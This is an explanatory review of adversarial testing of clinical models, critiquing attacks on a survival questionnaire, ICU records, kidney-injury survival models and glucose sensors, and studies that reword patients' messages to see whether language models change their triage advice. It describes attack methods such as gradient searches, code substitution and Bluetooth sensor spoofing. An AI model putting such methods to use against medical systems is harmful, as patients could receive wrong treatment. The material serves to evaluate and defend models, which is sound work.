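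That answer did not change the prediction that both women would survive, though both died within four years. It would change the prediction for anyone who scored between about 0.31 and 0.69, if it moved their score towards the threshold. Five of the 27 interviews that Shaham and colleagues printed ended in that range. Those 27 are examples, not a random sample, and a liver condition probably matters more than most answers and may matter less for other people. Still, they suggest that one false answer could change the prediction for a noticeable minority. A tester could measure how large that minority is by switching each answer in turn and rerunning the interview, which Liu did not report doing.

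### Rules that refer to missing inputs

A rule can restrict an attack only if the program uses the inputs that the rule mentions. Several of Liu's example rules mention inputs that this program doesn't use. Blood pressure is not among the 50 inputs, so the cap on systolic blood pressure, which would reject many real patients elsewhere, has no effect here. The inputs also omit glucose, which another rule requires to be high in people with diabetes, and exposure at work, which a rule about lung disease refers to.

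The list includes a column described as "Currently pregnant", but its name ends in 999, the code that Shaham and colleagues used for a missing answer. The column apparently records that the survey has no answer about pregnancy, so an attack can't use it to break the rule that pregnant people must be female and aged 15 to 50, for example by marking a man as pregnant.

It's unclear how many of the 247 rules could have rejected any altered record. Every record satisfies a rule about an input the model doesn't use, so adding such rules makes a test sound stricter without changing its result. A study should report how many rules apply to the model's inputs and how many altered records each rule rejected.

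### Missed deaths and false alarms

Liu's program was right for 89% of people in the test years, but 95.5% of people in the survey data survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right more often. The lower accuracy is not necessarily a fault, because training on equal numbers of deaths and survivals makes a program catch more of the people who will die but also predict death for many who will live. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the program finds people at risk.

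The low death rate also affects what the attack success rate measures. If 4.5% of people die and the program is right about 89%, then at most 4.5/89, or about 5%, of its correct predictions are deaths. A random sample of 1,000 correct predictions would include at most about 50 people who died. The other 950 or more survived, and an attack can only turn their predictions into false alarms. At an attack success rate of 33%, false alarms must therefore account for at least about 28 of the 33 percentage points. Whether an attack hides all of the correctly predicted deaths or none of them changes the rate by at most about five points.

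Liu doesn't report the two directions separately. The preprint describes the attacks as aiming for "the opposite (negative) class", which could mean the opposite of each person's prediction or survival for everyone. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the results, because survivors the program had already classified as low risk could not flip, so the rate could not have exceeded about 5%.

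### Which attack produced the numbers

In the methods section, Liu describes AutoAttack as the combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) published in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The table of settings describes it as a combination of the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini & Wagner attack. These are different tests. The original also can't run unchanged on this program, because one of its parts uses a loss that divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs:

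loss = −(z_y − highest other z) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here each z is the model's raw output for a class, z_y is the output for the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest outputs. AdaptiveFS has only two classes, death and survival, so there is no z₃. Liu's software also switched to another implementation whenever an attack failed, which makes it even harder to know which implementation ran.

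The percentages raise a similar doubt, because with 1,000 cases every attack success rate should be a whole number of tenths of a percent. AutoAttack's lowest and highest rates, before rounding, are 36.52% and 91.09%, which would mean 365.2 and 910.9 people. Each rate comes from a single budget and library, so averaging across budgets or libraries can't explain the fractions. Liu may have averaged repeated runs or used a different number of cases.

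One weakness in the test may have made the success rate too low. PGD and BIM took 40 steps, each a fortieth of the budget, so they could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went in the same direction. Croce and Hein say fixed step sizes are a common reason attacks fail, and their own version of PGD starts with steps of twice the budget. When they ran the original AutoAttack on more than 50 image models, nearly all proved less robust than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

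Listing a separate rate for each attack can also understate the danger. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends counting a case as a failure if any attack succeeds on it before calculating the rate. If one attack changes the model's output for half of the patients and another changes it for the other half, each attack has a success rate of 50%, but the combined failure rate is 100%.

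### Whether a false answer changes the interview

Liu plausibly claims that an altered answer can steer the program away from important questions, but the published results don't test this. That possibility is the main reason to study adaptive questionnaires separately. Liu's steps for the fast gradient sign method use a set of answers and a mask to calculate how to change the guess, but don't include choosing new questions. Liu also doesn't measure how many questions changed or how often the program stopped early.

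There is some evidence that choosing questions one at a time makes models more resilient. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) cites earlier research that found this effect. Shaham and colleagues gave their program one randomly chosen extra answer at the start of each interview, and its AUC fell only from 0.865 to 0.862. The extra answer was true, however, so the experiment shows that the program still works after an unplanned question, but it doesn't test the effect of a false answer.

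Asking four questions instead of fifty gives a patient fewer chances to mislead the program, but each answer then counts for more, so asking fewer questions could make the program either easier or harder to mislead. A false answer has no effect if the program never asks the question. Shaham and colleagues' program predicted one 83-year-old man's death without asking him anything. To measure these effects, a tester has to change an answer, rerun the interview from that point, and record both the new questions and the new prediction.

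### What Liu's study supports

Liu acknowledges several limits. The data come from a survey of the general population, not a clinic, and the test covers only 50 inputs and one prediction. The attacker has full knowledge of the program, which a real attacker would rarely have. Liu also accepts that people would probably notice the largest changes. Liu did not test other defences a clinic might use, such as rejecting uncertain predictions.

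With those limits, the study gives some evidence that a person who could edit the stored numbers directly could change many of this program's predictions. It doesn't establish how many predictions a patient could change by answering differently, or how many deaths the program would miss as a result. Attack rates measured with different budgets on different kinds of input aren't comparable, so Liu's comparison with the 15% to 25% found in earlier work on medical images doesn't support the suggestion that questionnaires are easier to attack.

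As of January 2026, Liu's preprint had only one version and no journal publication listed, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply. Others could repeat the work, because the survey data are public and Shaham and colleagues released the code for AdaptiveFS when they presented it at a machine-learning conference.

### A checklist for any attack success rate

Most of these checks take a few minutes with a calculator. If a study doesn't report a necessary number, its authors can usually supply it.

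| What to establish | How to check |
|---|---|
| What the percentage is a share of | Multiply it by the number of cases. The result should be close to a whole number of patients. |
| Whether the cases were correct before the attack | If not, subtract the model's ordinary errors. |
| What the budget allows | Convert it into years, kilograms and answer steps for at least three inputs. |
| Whether people can give the altered answers | Look for rounding, and compare the average change with the size of one switched answer. |
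| Whether the rules restrict anything | Find each input that a rule mentions in the list of the model's inputs. |
| Which direction the flips went | Ask for missed patients and false alarms separately. |
| How good the search was | With no limit on changes, the rate should approach 100%. |
| Whether attacks overlap | Ask how many patients at least one attack flipped. |
| Whether an average hides the pattern | Ask for the rate at each budget. |
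| Whether an adaptive questionnaire reacted | Ask whether the tester ran the interview again after each change. |

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends plotting the model's accuracy under attack at every budget, because the result at a single budget can mislead. It also warns against using the area under that curve to compare models whose accuracy differed before the attack. For a questionnaire, the horizontal axis should be the number of changed answers. Carlini and colleagues likewise suggest counting changed inputs when the inputs are yes or no.

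### The table a better study would print

The figures below are invented. They describe a test on 400 people whose deaths the program correctly predicted and 400 whose survival it correctly predicted. Choosing equal numbers avoids the shortage of deaths in Liu's sample, and the two test years include roughly 2,700 deaths. The tester reruns the interview after every change and shows a sample of the altered records to clinicians.

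| Permitted change | Deaths now predicted to survive | Survivors now predicted to die | Records clinicians found believable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer by one step, chosen at random | 2% | 1% | 98% |
| One answer by one step, chosen to do most damage | 9% | 6% | 97% |
| Up to three answers by one step each, chosen to do most damage | 24% | 17% | 88% |
| Any answers a patient might change to seem healthier | 71% | Not tested | 80% |
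| Any valid record | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

The first two rows show how much worse a chosen change is than a random one of the same size, and the last row confirms that the search works. A hospital worried about honest mistakes would look mainly at the first three rows. An insurer whose applicants want to seem healthy would care most about the 71% and which answers produced it.

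## Testing models that read coded and measured health records

Unlike a questionnaire, which one person usually fills in at one moment, a hospital record grows for days or years as many people and machines add to it. A bedside monitor sends a new heart rate every few minutes, a laboratory returns a blood result once or twice a day, and a coder files the diagnoses after the patient has gone home. A model that processes these entries in order may react differently to the same error depending on when the error occurs.

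A blood result can be wrong by any amount, but a diagnosis code is either in the record or not, so the smallest change an attack can make is to add, remove or replace one whole code. A realistic attack can change only the entries that one person or organisation controls.

### Which measurements matter most if they are wrong

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, used an attack to find which entries in a medical record a hospital most needs to get right. They trained a neural network on 37,559 intensive-care records to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Each record had 19 measurements for each of 48 hours, or 912 entries. The network's AUC was 0.91, and they attacked only the records it had classified correctly.

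Shifting all 912 entries slightly could create signs of a disease the patient never had, so Sun and colleagues looked for flips that changed only a few. Their attack makes this sum as small as possible:

max(z_now − z_opposite, −κ) + λ · Σ |x′ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ|

Here z_now is the network's raw output for its current prediction, and z_opposite is its raw output for the opposite prediction. The first part shrinks as z_opposite rises relative to z_now, and stops shrinking once z_opposite exceeds z_now by κ, which is usually 0. The second part adds up the changes to every measurement j at every hour i. At each step, the algorithm cancels changes smaller than λ, so a larger λ leaves fewer entries altered.

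They repeated the attack with different values of λ and kept the flip with the lowest value of

D = √(M² + 2P²)

M is the largest change to any entry, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the share of entries changed. The factor of 2 is meant to favour changes to few entries, but M still affects D much more than P does at typical values. For example, if M is 0.15 and P is 3%, D is 0.156. Doubling P raises D only to 0.172, while doubling M raises it to 0.303.

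For more than half of the patients the network predicted would survive, the attack could change the prediction to death by altering about 27 entries (3%), each by less than 0.15. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder.

To compare measurements, Sun and colleagues calculated a susceptibility score. For each measurement at each hour, they multiplied the largest change in any patient by the share of patients whose entry the attack changed. They then added up the results over the 48 hours. These measurements scored highest:

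| Rank | Survival changed to death | Score | Death changed to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide in the blood | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | Acidity (pH) | 0.54 |

The ranking depends heavily on the direction of the attack. Lactate ranks third of 19 when the attack makes the model miss a death but sixteenth when it creates a false alarm, and glucose shows nearly the opposite pattern. A hospital worried about missed deaths would therefore double-check different results from one worried about false alarms.

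A measurement can score high even when a tiny error isn't enough to flip the prediction. Suppose that, at one hour, the attack changes potassium in half of the patients by at most 0.05, and albumin in a tenth of them by up to 0.6. Potassium scores 0.025 and albumin 0.06, even though small errors in potassium affect far more patients. The largest change can also come from a single unusual patient. For a safety test, it's more useful to shift each measurement by its ordinary error and count how many predictions flip.

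The 912 entries also include many values that nobody measured. Laboratories don't test sodium every hour, so Sun and colleagues filled the gaps with the average of the patient's other readings. An attack on a single hour may therefore change one of these averages. A real laboratory error would change both the measured result and the averages calculated from it. To imitate a real error, a tester should change the original result and then fill the gaps again. Sun and colleagues did not impose strict constraints on their attack, because they wanted to find sensitive entries rather than imitate realistic mistakes.

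The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours, but the timing of an error also affected which way the prediction moved. In two sample patients, overestimating sodium several hours before the prediction moved it towards survival, while the same error at the time of the prediction could move it towards death. A test that places every error in the final hour would miss this difference.

### Reversing a waiting list by changing codes

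*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on survival models, which predict how long a patient has until an event. The event here was acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A hospital could use the predictions to decide whom to treat first. The data covered 77,809 patients, with an average of 66 codes each. The researchers trained four models on 69,599 patients and attacked the records of 3,549.

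About 84% of the patients had no kidney injury while the hospital was following them. For these patients, the researchers know only that any injury came later than the last observation. They therefore judged the models mainly by the concordance index, which measures whether a model puts patients in the right order:

C = (pairs in the right order + half of the tied pairs) / all comparable pairs

A pair is comparable if the records show which patient had the injury first. Suppose Ann has a kidney injury in year 2, Bob has one in year 5, and Carol is still free of injury when her records end in year 6. All three pairs are comparable. If a model predicts years 3, 4 and 7, it puts every pair in the right order and the index is 1. If it predicts 7, 4 and 3, the index is 0, and guessing gives about 0.5.

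An index near zero therefore means that the ranking is reversed, not that the model has lost all its information. At 0.08, about 92% of comparable pairs are in the wrong order, and reversing the list would give a better ranking than the original model did.

| Model | Before the attack | After the random comparison attack | After SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
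| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The published starting index for N-MTLR is 0.52 in one column and 0.62 in another. These values should match, because the index before an attack can't depend on which patients the attacker later chooses. DeepHit has a similar discrepancy. The random attack is a poor guide to accidental coding errors. Errors with no particular direction should pull the index towards 0.5, so a fall to 0.33 suggests that this attack also favoured changes in the harmful direction.

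SurvAttack reached such low values by using the patients' real outcomes. It made patients who had stayed free of injury look urgent, then made patients who had developed one look safe. Most comparable pairs contain one patient of each kind, so this alone reverses most of the ranking. When the test included only patients who had developed an injury, CoxCC's index fell much less, from 0.55 to 0.46.

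Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also wanted to reverse the order among the injured patients. As they describe it, the attack starts with the patient injured earliest and gives each patient injured later a longer predicted time. That would put the patients in the correct order, so anyone repeating the test would need to start with the patient injured latest.

The attack is black-box and takes about 18 seconds per patient, but the attacker must also be able to edit thousands of records and know in advance how the patients will fare. The 0.08 is best read as the worst that such an attacker could do. Moving one patient up the list requires much less, and a tester can measure that threat by changing one record and counting how many places the patient moves.

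### Whether the changed codes are subtle

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues call their changes subtle and clinically compatible, and they used three rules to keep them so. One rule was that an added or replacement code had to belong to the same small group as an existing one in a standard classification of diseases or drugs. Another was that the two codes had to occur together often enough, with a threshold of 0.75 for the share of patients with the existing code who also have the new one. This second rule is meant to stop the attack from adding type 1 diabetes to the record of a patient with type 2, since the two are close in the classification but rarely occur together.

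The last rule compares the whole record before and after the attack. A neural network turns each version into a list of numbers, E and E′, and the attack must keep their similarity at 0.90 or above:

similarity = (E · E′) / (‖E‖ ‖E′‖)

Despite these rules, the diagnosis the attack added most often was a heart attack, in 12.4% of attacks. A clinician who knew the patient would be unlikely to miss this addition. The model may also be right to respond to it, because Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research in which a heart attack raised the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold. Another frequent addition, in 6.4% of attacks, was a class of prostaglandins used mainly to induce labour or end a pregnancy, even though the patients' average age was about 60 and just over half were men.

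It's doubtful whether the rule about codes occurring together worked as described. The attack added acute myocarditis, a rare inflammation of the heart muscle, in 5.5% of cases. It is hard to see how three quarters of the patients with any related code could also have that disease.

The similarity rule was also loose. In a case study, the attack made 11 changes to a record of 44 codes, removing two, replacing four and adding five. The patient's predicted time to injury fell from 6.0 to 4.3, yet the similarity was still 0.96. To interpret the 0.90 threshold, a tester could ask two coders to code the same hospital stay independently and calculate the similarity of their versions, then calculate the similarity between records of unrelated patients. If unrelated patients' records often score above 0.90, the rule excludes very little.

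Some of the changes were smaller. In the same case study, the attack replaced one type of sedative with another, and elsewhere it removed codes for general symptoms or high blood pressure. A useful report would distinguish between different ways of coding the same condition, omitted codes and false diagnoses. Only the first leaves both the patient's condition and the record's meaning largely unchanged.

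### False readings from sensors

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, studied apps that predict a diabetic patient's blood glucose and recommend an insulin dose. In the attack they considered, someone intercepts the Bluetooth signal from the glucose sensor and replaces its readings, but can't alter the meals and doses the patient enters by hand. The attacker wants the app to predict high glucose when the real level is normal or low. The app might then recommend insulin the patient doesn't need, which can be fatal.

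*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from six patients to twelve. The false readings started at 125 mg/dL for fasting patients and 180 mg/dL after a meal, and went up to 499 mg/dL, the highest reading in the data. Among the original six, the share of normal readings that became false predictions of high glucose reached 100% in some patients when fasting and 97.9% after meals, but was only 67.4% and 44.2% in others, differences that an average would have hidden.

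These rates mostly show that the model relies on its sensor. If a sensor reads 180 when the true glucose level is 90, a prediction of high glucose is reasonable, and the remedy is to secure the sensor. Minor sensor errors need a separate test with smaller changes.

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used some smaller changes and tested two more models, altering one type of reading in each. One attack changes glucose by at most 20 mg/dL, close to the glucose model's typical error of 18 mg/dL when it predicts half an hour ahead. For a model that predicts death, they set pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200 beats per minute. The highest rate in the data was 130, so a simple upper limit would reject every altered value, although they call the range plausible. For a sepsis model, they set heart rates to between 120 and 140. Those rates are believable in intensive care, but a fast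 heartbeat is a common sign of sepsis, so the model may be right to respond to them.

The researchers also tested whether software could detect the altered readings. Programs that flag unusual readings caught about 71% of the altered ones on average when trained with the researchers' preferred method. The attacks were easier to hide in patients whose glucose was often abnormal. The simulated attackers did not know about these programs, so an attacker who did could probably hide more of the altered readings.

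Testing a model against instrument error makes sense only if its inputs come from instruments. In *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 1,006 hospital patients in Moscow would develop long COVID. They describe their attacks as imitating laboratory measurement noise, but the inputs were age, smoking and existing illnesses. Moving a recorded illness a tenth of the way from no to yes doesn't resemble any laboratory error.

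The fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.1, lowered the model's AUC from 0.589 to 0.503. Projected gradient descent had a budget of 0.3 but lowered the AUC only to 0.536, which suggests a weak search. Its 20 steps of 0.01 could use only 0.2 of that budget. The model was little better than guessing before the attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how well a useful model would withstand them.

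### Changes with a known right answer

In many of these attacks, it's unclear whether the prediction should have changed. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing changes for which the right response is known in advance. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) tests glucose forecasts on pairs of inputs that differ in insulin. Other things being equal, more insulin should lower the forecast, but the study found that the forecast can rise instead. This is clearly a mistake, and a tester can find it without an attacker or an elaborate search.

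*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tries the opposite, a change that should make little difference. It examines models that recommend treatment for sepsis. The test adds random noise to creatinine at every time step, leaves blood pressure and other measurements of circulation alone, and calculates

S = average of ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖

where π(s) is the recommendation for the original record and π(s′) is the recommendation for the noisy one. A sound model should have an S close to zero.

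This assumes that creatinine is unimportant to the decision. Creatinine reflects how well the kidneys work, and doctors use it to judge how severe sepsis is, so some response to changes in it may be justified. The noise is also unrealistic if its standard deviation of 0.5 is in mg/dL. A healthy value of about 1.0 could then jump to 1.5 and fall to 0.5 at the next step, while real creatinine levels usually change more gradually.

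The study also converts S into a relative score, 1/(1 + S), scaled so that the best model gets 100%. Two models with S values of 4 and 9 would score 100% and 50%, even though neither S is close to zero. A hospital deciding whether a model is good enough needs S itself, preferably expressed as a change in dose.

### Substitutes for products in use

None of these studies attacked a product in use. DreaMed Advisor Pro, an app authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, prompted the 2024 glucose study, but the app's algorithm is confidential, so Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a published model that does a similar job. The real app may filter its readings or limit its doses in ways the substitute does not.

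The researchers also examined public documents on 20 authorised devices that use machine learning. Nine were compatible with equipment, such as cameras and heart monitors, that had known security weaknesses. The researchers present these weaknesses as potential risks, not as proof that anyone could mislead the devices. A supplier, or a hospital with a test copy of the product, could check this directly by running altered copies of past records through the product and counting how many recommendations change.

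## Testing language models that read patients' messages

Patients with the same illness may describe it in two tidy sentences or a full page of capitals. A language model that sorts messages for a clinic should give the same advice in either case. A tester can check this by rewriting a message without changing its clinical facts and seeing whether the advice changes.

### Changing the words but not the facts

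For a message m, the permitted set is

P(m) = { m′ : F(m′) = F(m), and someone could plausibly send m′ }

F(m) is the list of clinical facts in the message, including symptoms, their severity and timing, medicines, past illnesses, and anything the patient says they don't have. A perturbation budget that counts changed letters works badly for these messages. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" reverses a fact by removing only two letters. Typing the whole message in capitals changes nearly every letter but leaves the facts the same.

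Suppose a patient writes: "I've had tightness in my chest since yesterday when I climb stairs. It stops when I sit down. I take 50 mg of atenolol."

| What changes | Keeps the facts | Changes a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "tightnes in my chest" | "500 mg of atenolol" |
| Wording | "when I go up stairs" | "when I walk around" |
| Tone | "Oh god, I've had tightness in my chest" | "I've had really terrible tightness in my chest" |
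| Layout | A blank line between sentences | A form that cuts off the last sentence |
| Language | A faithful translation | A translation that turns "tightness" into "stabbing pain" |

Tone is the hardest of these changes to judge. Words such as "very" and "really" can make a symptom sound more severe, and "I think I fainted" leaves a doctor less certain than "I fainted". The patient's sex is also a clinical fact, because it affects how likely many diseases are. Swapping it is a useful test for unfair treatment, but patients don't make that change in their own messages.

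A false report of "crushing pain" changes a fact, so it falls outside this set. But patients can manipulate a model without lying, for instance by adding exclamation marks if they learn that these get a faster reply. The tester samples the ways patients ordinarily write to test honest variation, and searches for the wording that changes the advice most to test manipulation.

### How clinicians can check that the facts are the same

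The most direct way to check that two versions of a patient's message contain the same facts is to have two clinicians list the facts in each, without knowing which is the original or what the model advised. The tester can include a few pairs whose facts do differ, to find out whether the clinicians notice.

This check matters because researchers often have a language model rewrite the messages, and rewriting can alter facts. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to summarize patients' answers without changing the content. They gave it an example to follow in which a patient who says there is "no mention of a family history" of heart disease is summarized as having no such history. A doctor would find that summary reassuring, but would treat the family history as unknown after reading the patient's own answer.

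Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, checked indirectly whether different versions of a case were clinically equivalent. Three doctors read each version, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the doctors' majority yes-or-no recommendation stayed the same across versions. They acknowledge that an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent. A rewrite could turn moderate pain into severe pain, and the doctors might tell the patient to come in either way. Doctors also disagree about identical messages, so the check will discard some faithful rewrites.

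### Separating the change from the model's own randomness

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so the same message can get different advice on two runs. To tell how much of a difference in advice comes from rewriting the message, the tester must also run the original several times.

Suppose the model advises staying at home with probability p for the original and q for the altered version. Then:

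two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)

a run of each version disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

the second minus the first = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

If p is 10% and q is 20%, the disagreement rates are 18% and 26%, so the rewrite appears to add 8 percentage points. But if p is 50% and q is 90%, both rates are 50% and the rewrite appears to have no effect, although far more patients would now be told to stay at home. Because subtracting one disagreement rate from the other can hide large changes in cases where the model was undecided, a report should also give p and q.

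Some researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, or take the majority answer from three runs. Both make a test easier to repeat but can understate how often patients would get wrong advice. If a model wrongly advises staying at home in 30% of runs, the majority answer from three runs is wrong only about 22% of the time, but a patient normally gets just one answer. The tester should use the product's own settings and count each answer separately.

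### Nine changes to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond to changes to patients' messages that shouldn't affect treatment. They used questions from cancer patients, with summaries of the patients' records written by GPT-4, and health questions from Reddit. After removing conditions tied to one sex, they had 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts.

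They altered each message in nine ways. A language model swapped the patient's sex, removed it, made the tone uncertain, or made it "colorful" with exclamations and words such as "really". Simple programs turned full stops into exclamation marks, changed all the letters to capitals or lowercase, and added typos or extra spaces.

The typos are harsher than most real ones. The program altered 3% of character positions, affecting about one word in six, and produced words such as "somekthing" and "feWw". People more often hit a neighbouring key, and a phone may then substitute a different real word, which is more likely to change a fact than a garbled word is.

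Gourabathina and colleagues tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Each model answered every message three times at a temperature of 0.7. The smaller Llama model then labeled each answer by whether it advised the patient to manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test, referral or other resource.

The table gives the results for managing at home. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the rate after the change and the rate when the researchers reran the original message.

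| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to staying at home | Wrongly changed to staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Sex removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
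| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Published average | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the study's best-known finding, a rise of 7% to 9%, as an increase in suggestions to self-manage. But the paper applies that range to the first column, which counts changes in both directions. Changes towards staying at home rose by about 5 points, and wrong changes of that kind, which could delay treatment, rose by about 4. All of these are percentage-point increases, and the main results don't give the starting rates needed to calculate relative increases.

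Even the averages are uncertain, because the nine rows average 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6, not the published 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1. The individual rows range from 5.4 to 12.9, which is wider than "7 to 9".

An appendix reports the same test at a temperature of zero, but its text and table conflict. The text is based on the assumption that unaltered messages always get the same answer, but in the table, the advice for those messages changed 24% of the time. If the table is right, a colourful tone added only 1.5 percentage points to the changes in home-care advice and capitals added 0.2, but the effects were much larger if the text is right. The results at a temperature of 0.7 are the better guide until someone resolves the conflict.

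Overall accuracy on these messages hardly changed, even though more patients wrongly received advice to stay at home. Other errors must therefore have become less common, and a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that they set out to show that answers change, not that a particular rewrite reliably shifts them in one direction.

### Larger errors for female patients

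After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. MIT News reports the figure without mentioning that it comes from this one change. The figure is probably a difference in percentage points, since the paper plots the gaps between the sexes as differences in rates.

For most of the nine changes, advice about visits changed more often for women than for men, and more women wrongly lost a recommendation to come in. Advice about managing at home changed more for men in several tests, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to manage at home.

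This finding is based on few patients. Doctors' answers were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts, which would be about 137 messages if those shares apply after the exclusions. If half came from women, 7 percentage points would be about five women. Running four models three times each only adds more answers about the same patients.

The men and women also had different illnesses. If more of the women's cases were borderline, any change to the text would change the advice for women more often, even if the models ignored sex. A better test would give the model the same case as a man and as a woman, add the same extra spaces to both, and compare the errors. It should exclude cases where sex affects the correct advice.

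Gourabathina and colleagues also had the models diagnose 1,333 written cases, both by reading each case directly and through simulated conversations between a patient and a doctor. The changes lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the model read the case directly and 7.6 points in a conversation of several turns. Conversation therefore apparently made little difference, although the researchers conclude that it makes the problem worse.

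### Comparing models with people

A model's instability is easier to judge when compared with that of the people who would otherwise read the messages. MedPerturb contains 800 texts based on 200 cases, with three human readers for each text. The readers were 36 medical students, though Gourabathina and colleagues call them clinicians. The models came from the same families as those in the earlier study.

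On average, the students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and almost always recommended a test or referral. The researchers compared stability using mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original messages predict the answers to the altered ones. The students scored higher for nearly every change of sex or tone, so the researchers concluded that the models were more sensitive to these changes.

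Mutual information is a poor measure of stability when a model nearly always gives the same answer. A model that gives the answer "don't stay at home" for every patient, before and after every change, is perfectly stable but scores zero because its answers never vary. A reader who answers yes for half the patients and changes one answer in ten scores about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The students' higher scores may therefore partly reflect their more varied answers. Counting the answers that changed would settle whether they do.

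Gourabathina and colleagues did count changes when they tested summaries and simulated conversations written by GPT-4. The students changed their recommendations about 20% more than the models did. After reading summaries, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often. Some of that change may come from differences between students, because no student saw two versions of a case and the students agreed only modestly even on the same text. The summaries may also have lost information, since the simulated patient mentioned only what the simulated doctor asked about.

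*Sense and Sensitivity* used ten qualified doctors and a larger set of cases. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority on 91.7% of recommendations, compared with 90.5% for individual doctors. Giving the messages a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 10.1 percentage points and that of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, by 15.9.

The next table covers only cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. It gives the average change in agreement across four rewrites, in percentage points.

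| Recommendation | Doctors | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | MedGemma-27B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | +0.5 | −2.2 | −4.6 | −3.7 | −6.9 | −0.7 |
| Visit | +0.5 | −6.0 | −2.5 | −0.2 | −16.3 | −12.5 |
| Test or referral | +1.4 | −2.6 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −15.6 | −19.5 |
| Overall | +0.8 | −3.6 | −3.5 | −1.3 | −13.0 | −14.2 |

DeepSeek's overall figure of −0.7 doesn't match the other three, which average −10.9. The overall figure is a simple average in every other column, so −0.7 may be a misprint for −10.7.

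The doctors look steady in this table because the researchers kept only cases where the doctors' majority hadn't changed. In those cases, some models often changed their advice while others rarely did. MedGemma was among the steadiest but agreed least with the doctors on the original messages. Stability is only useful alongside accuracy, since a model that tells every patient to come in never changes its advice.

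Gourabathina and colleagues also found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and that rewriting the messages often made this worse. The earlier study had emphasised the risk of too little care. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different models and two of the earlier study's three main measures counted only changes towards less care. A hospital therefore can't assume which way its own model will err.

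### When patients write in another language or dialect

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) wrote 20 cases in Standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, and NatLAS, a model built for Nigerian languages and accents, to choose between COVID-19, another pneumonia and no illness.

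| | Llama 3.1: correct | Llama 3.1: same diagnosis as in English | NatLAS: correct | NatLAS: same diagnosis as in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 16 of 20 | – | 17 of 20 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Yoruba-inflected English | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

NatLAS did better in Standard English but changed half of its diagnoses in Pidgin. Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that its training data contained formal Pidgin rather than the kind people speak in clinics. A hospital shouldn't assume that a model made for a region can handle how patients there talk.

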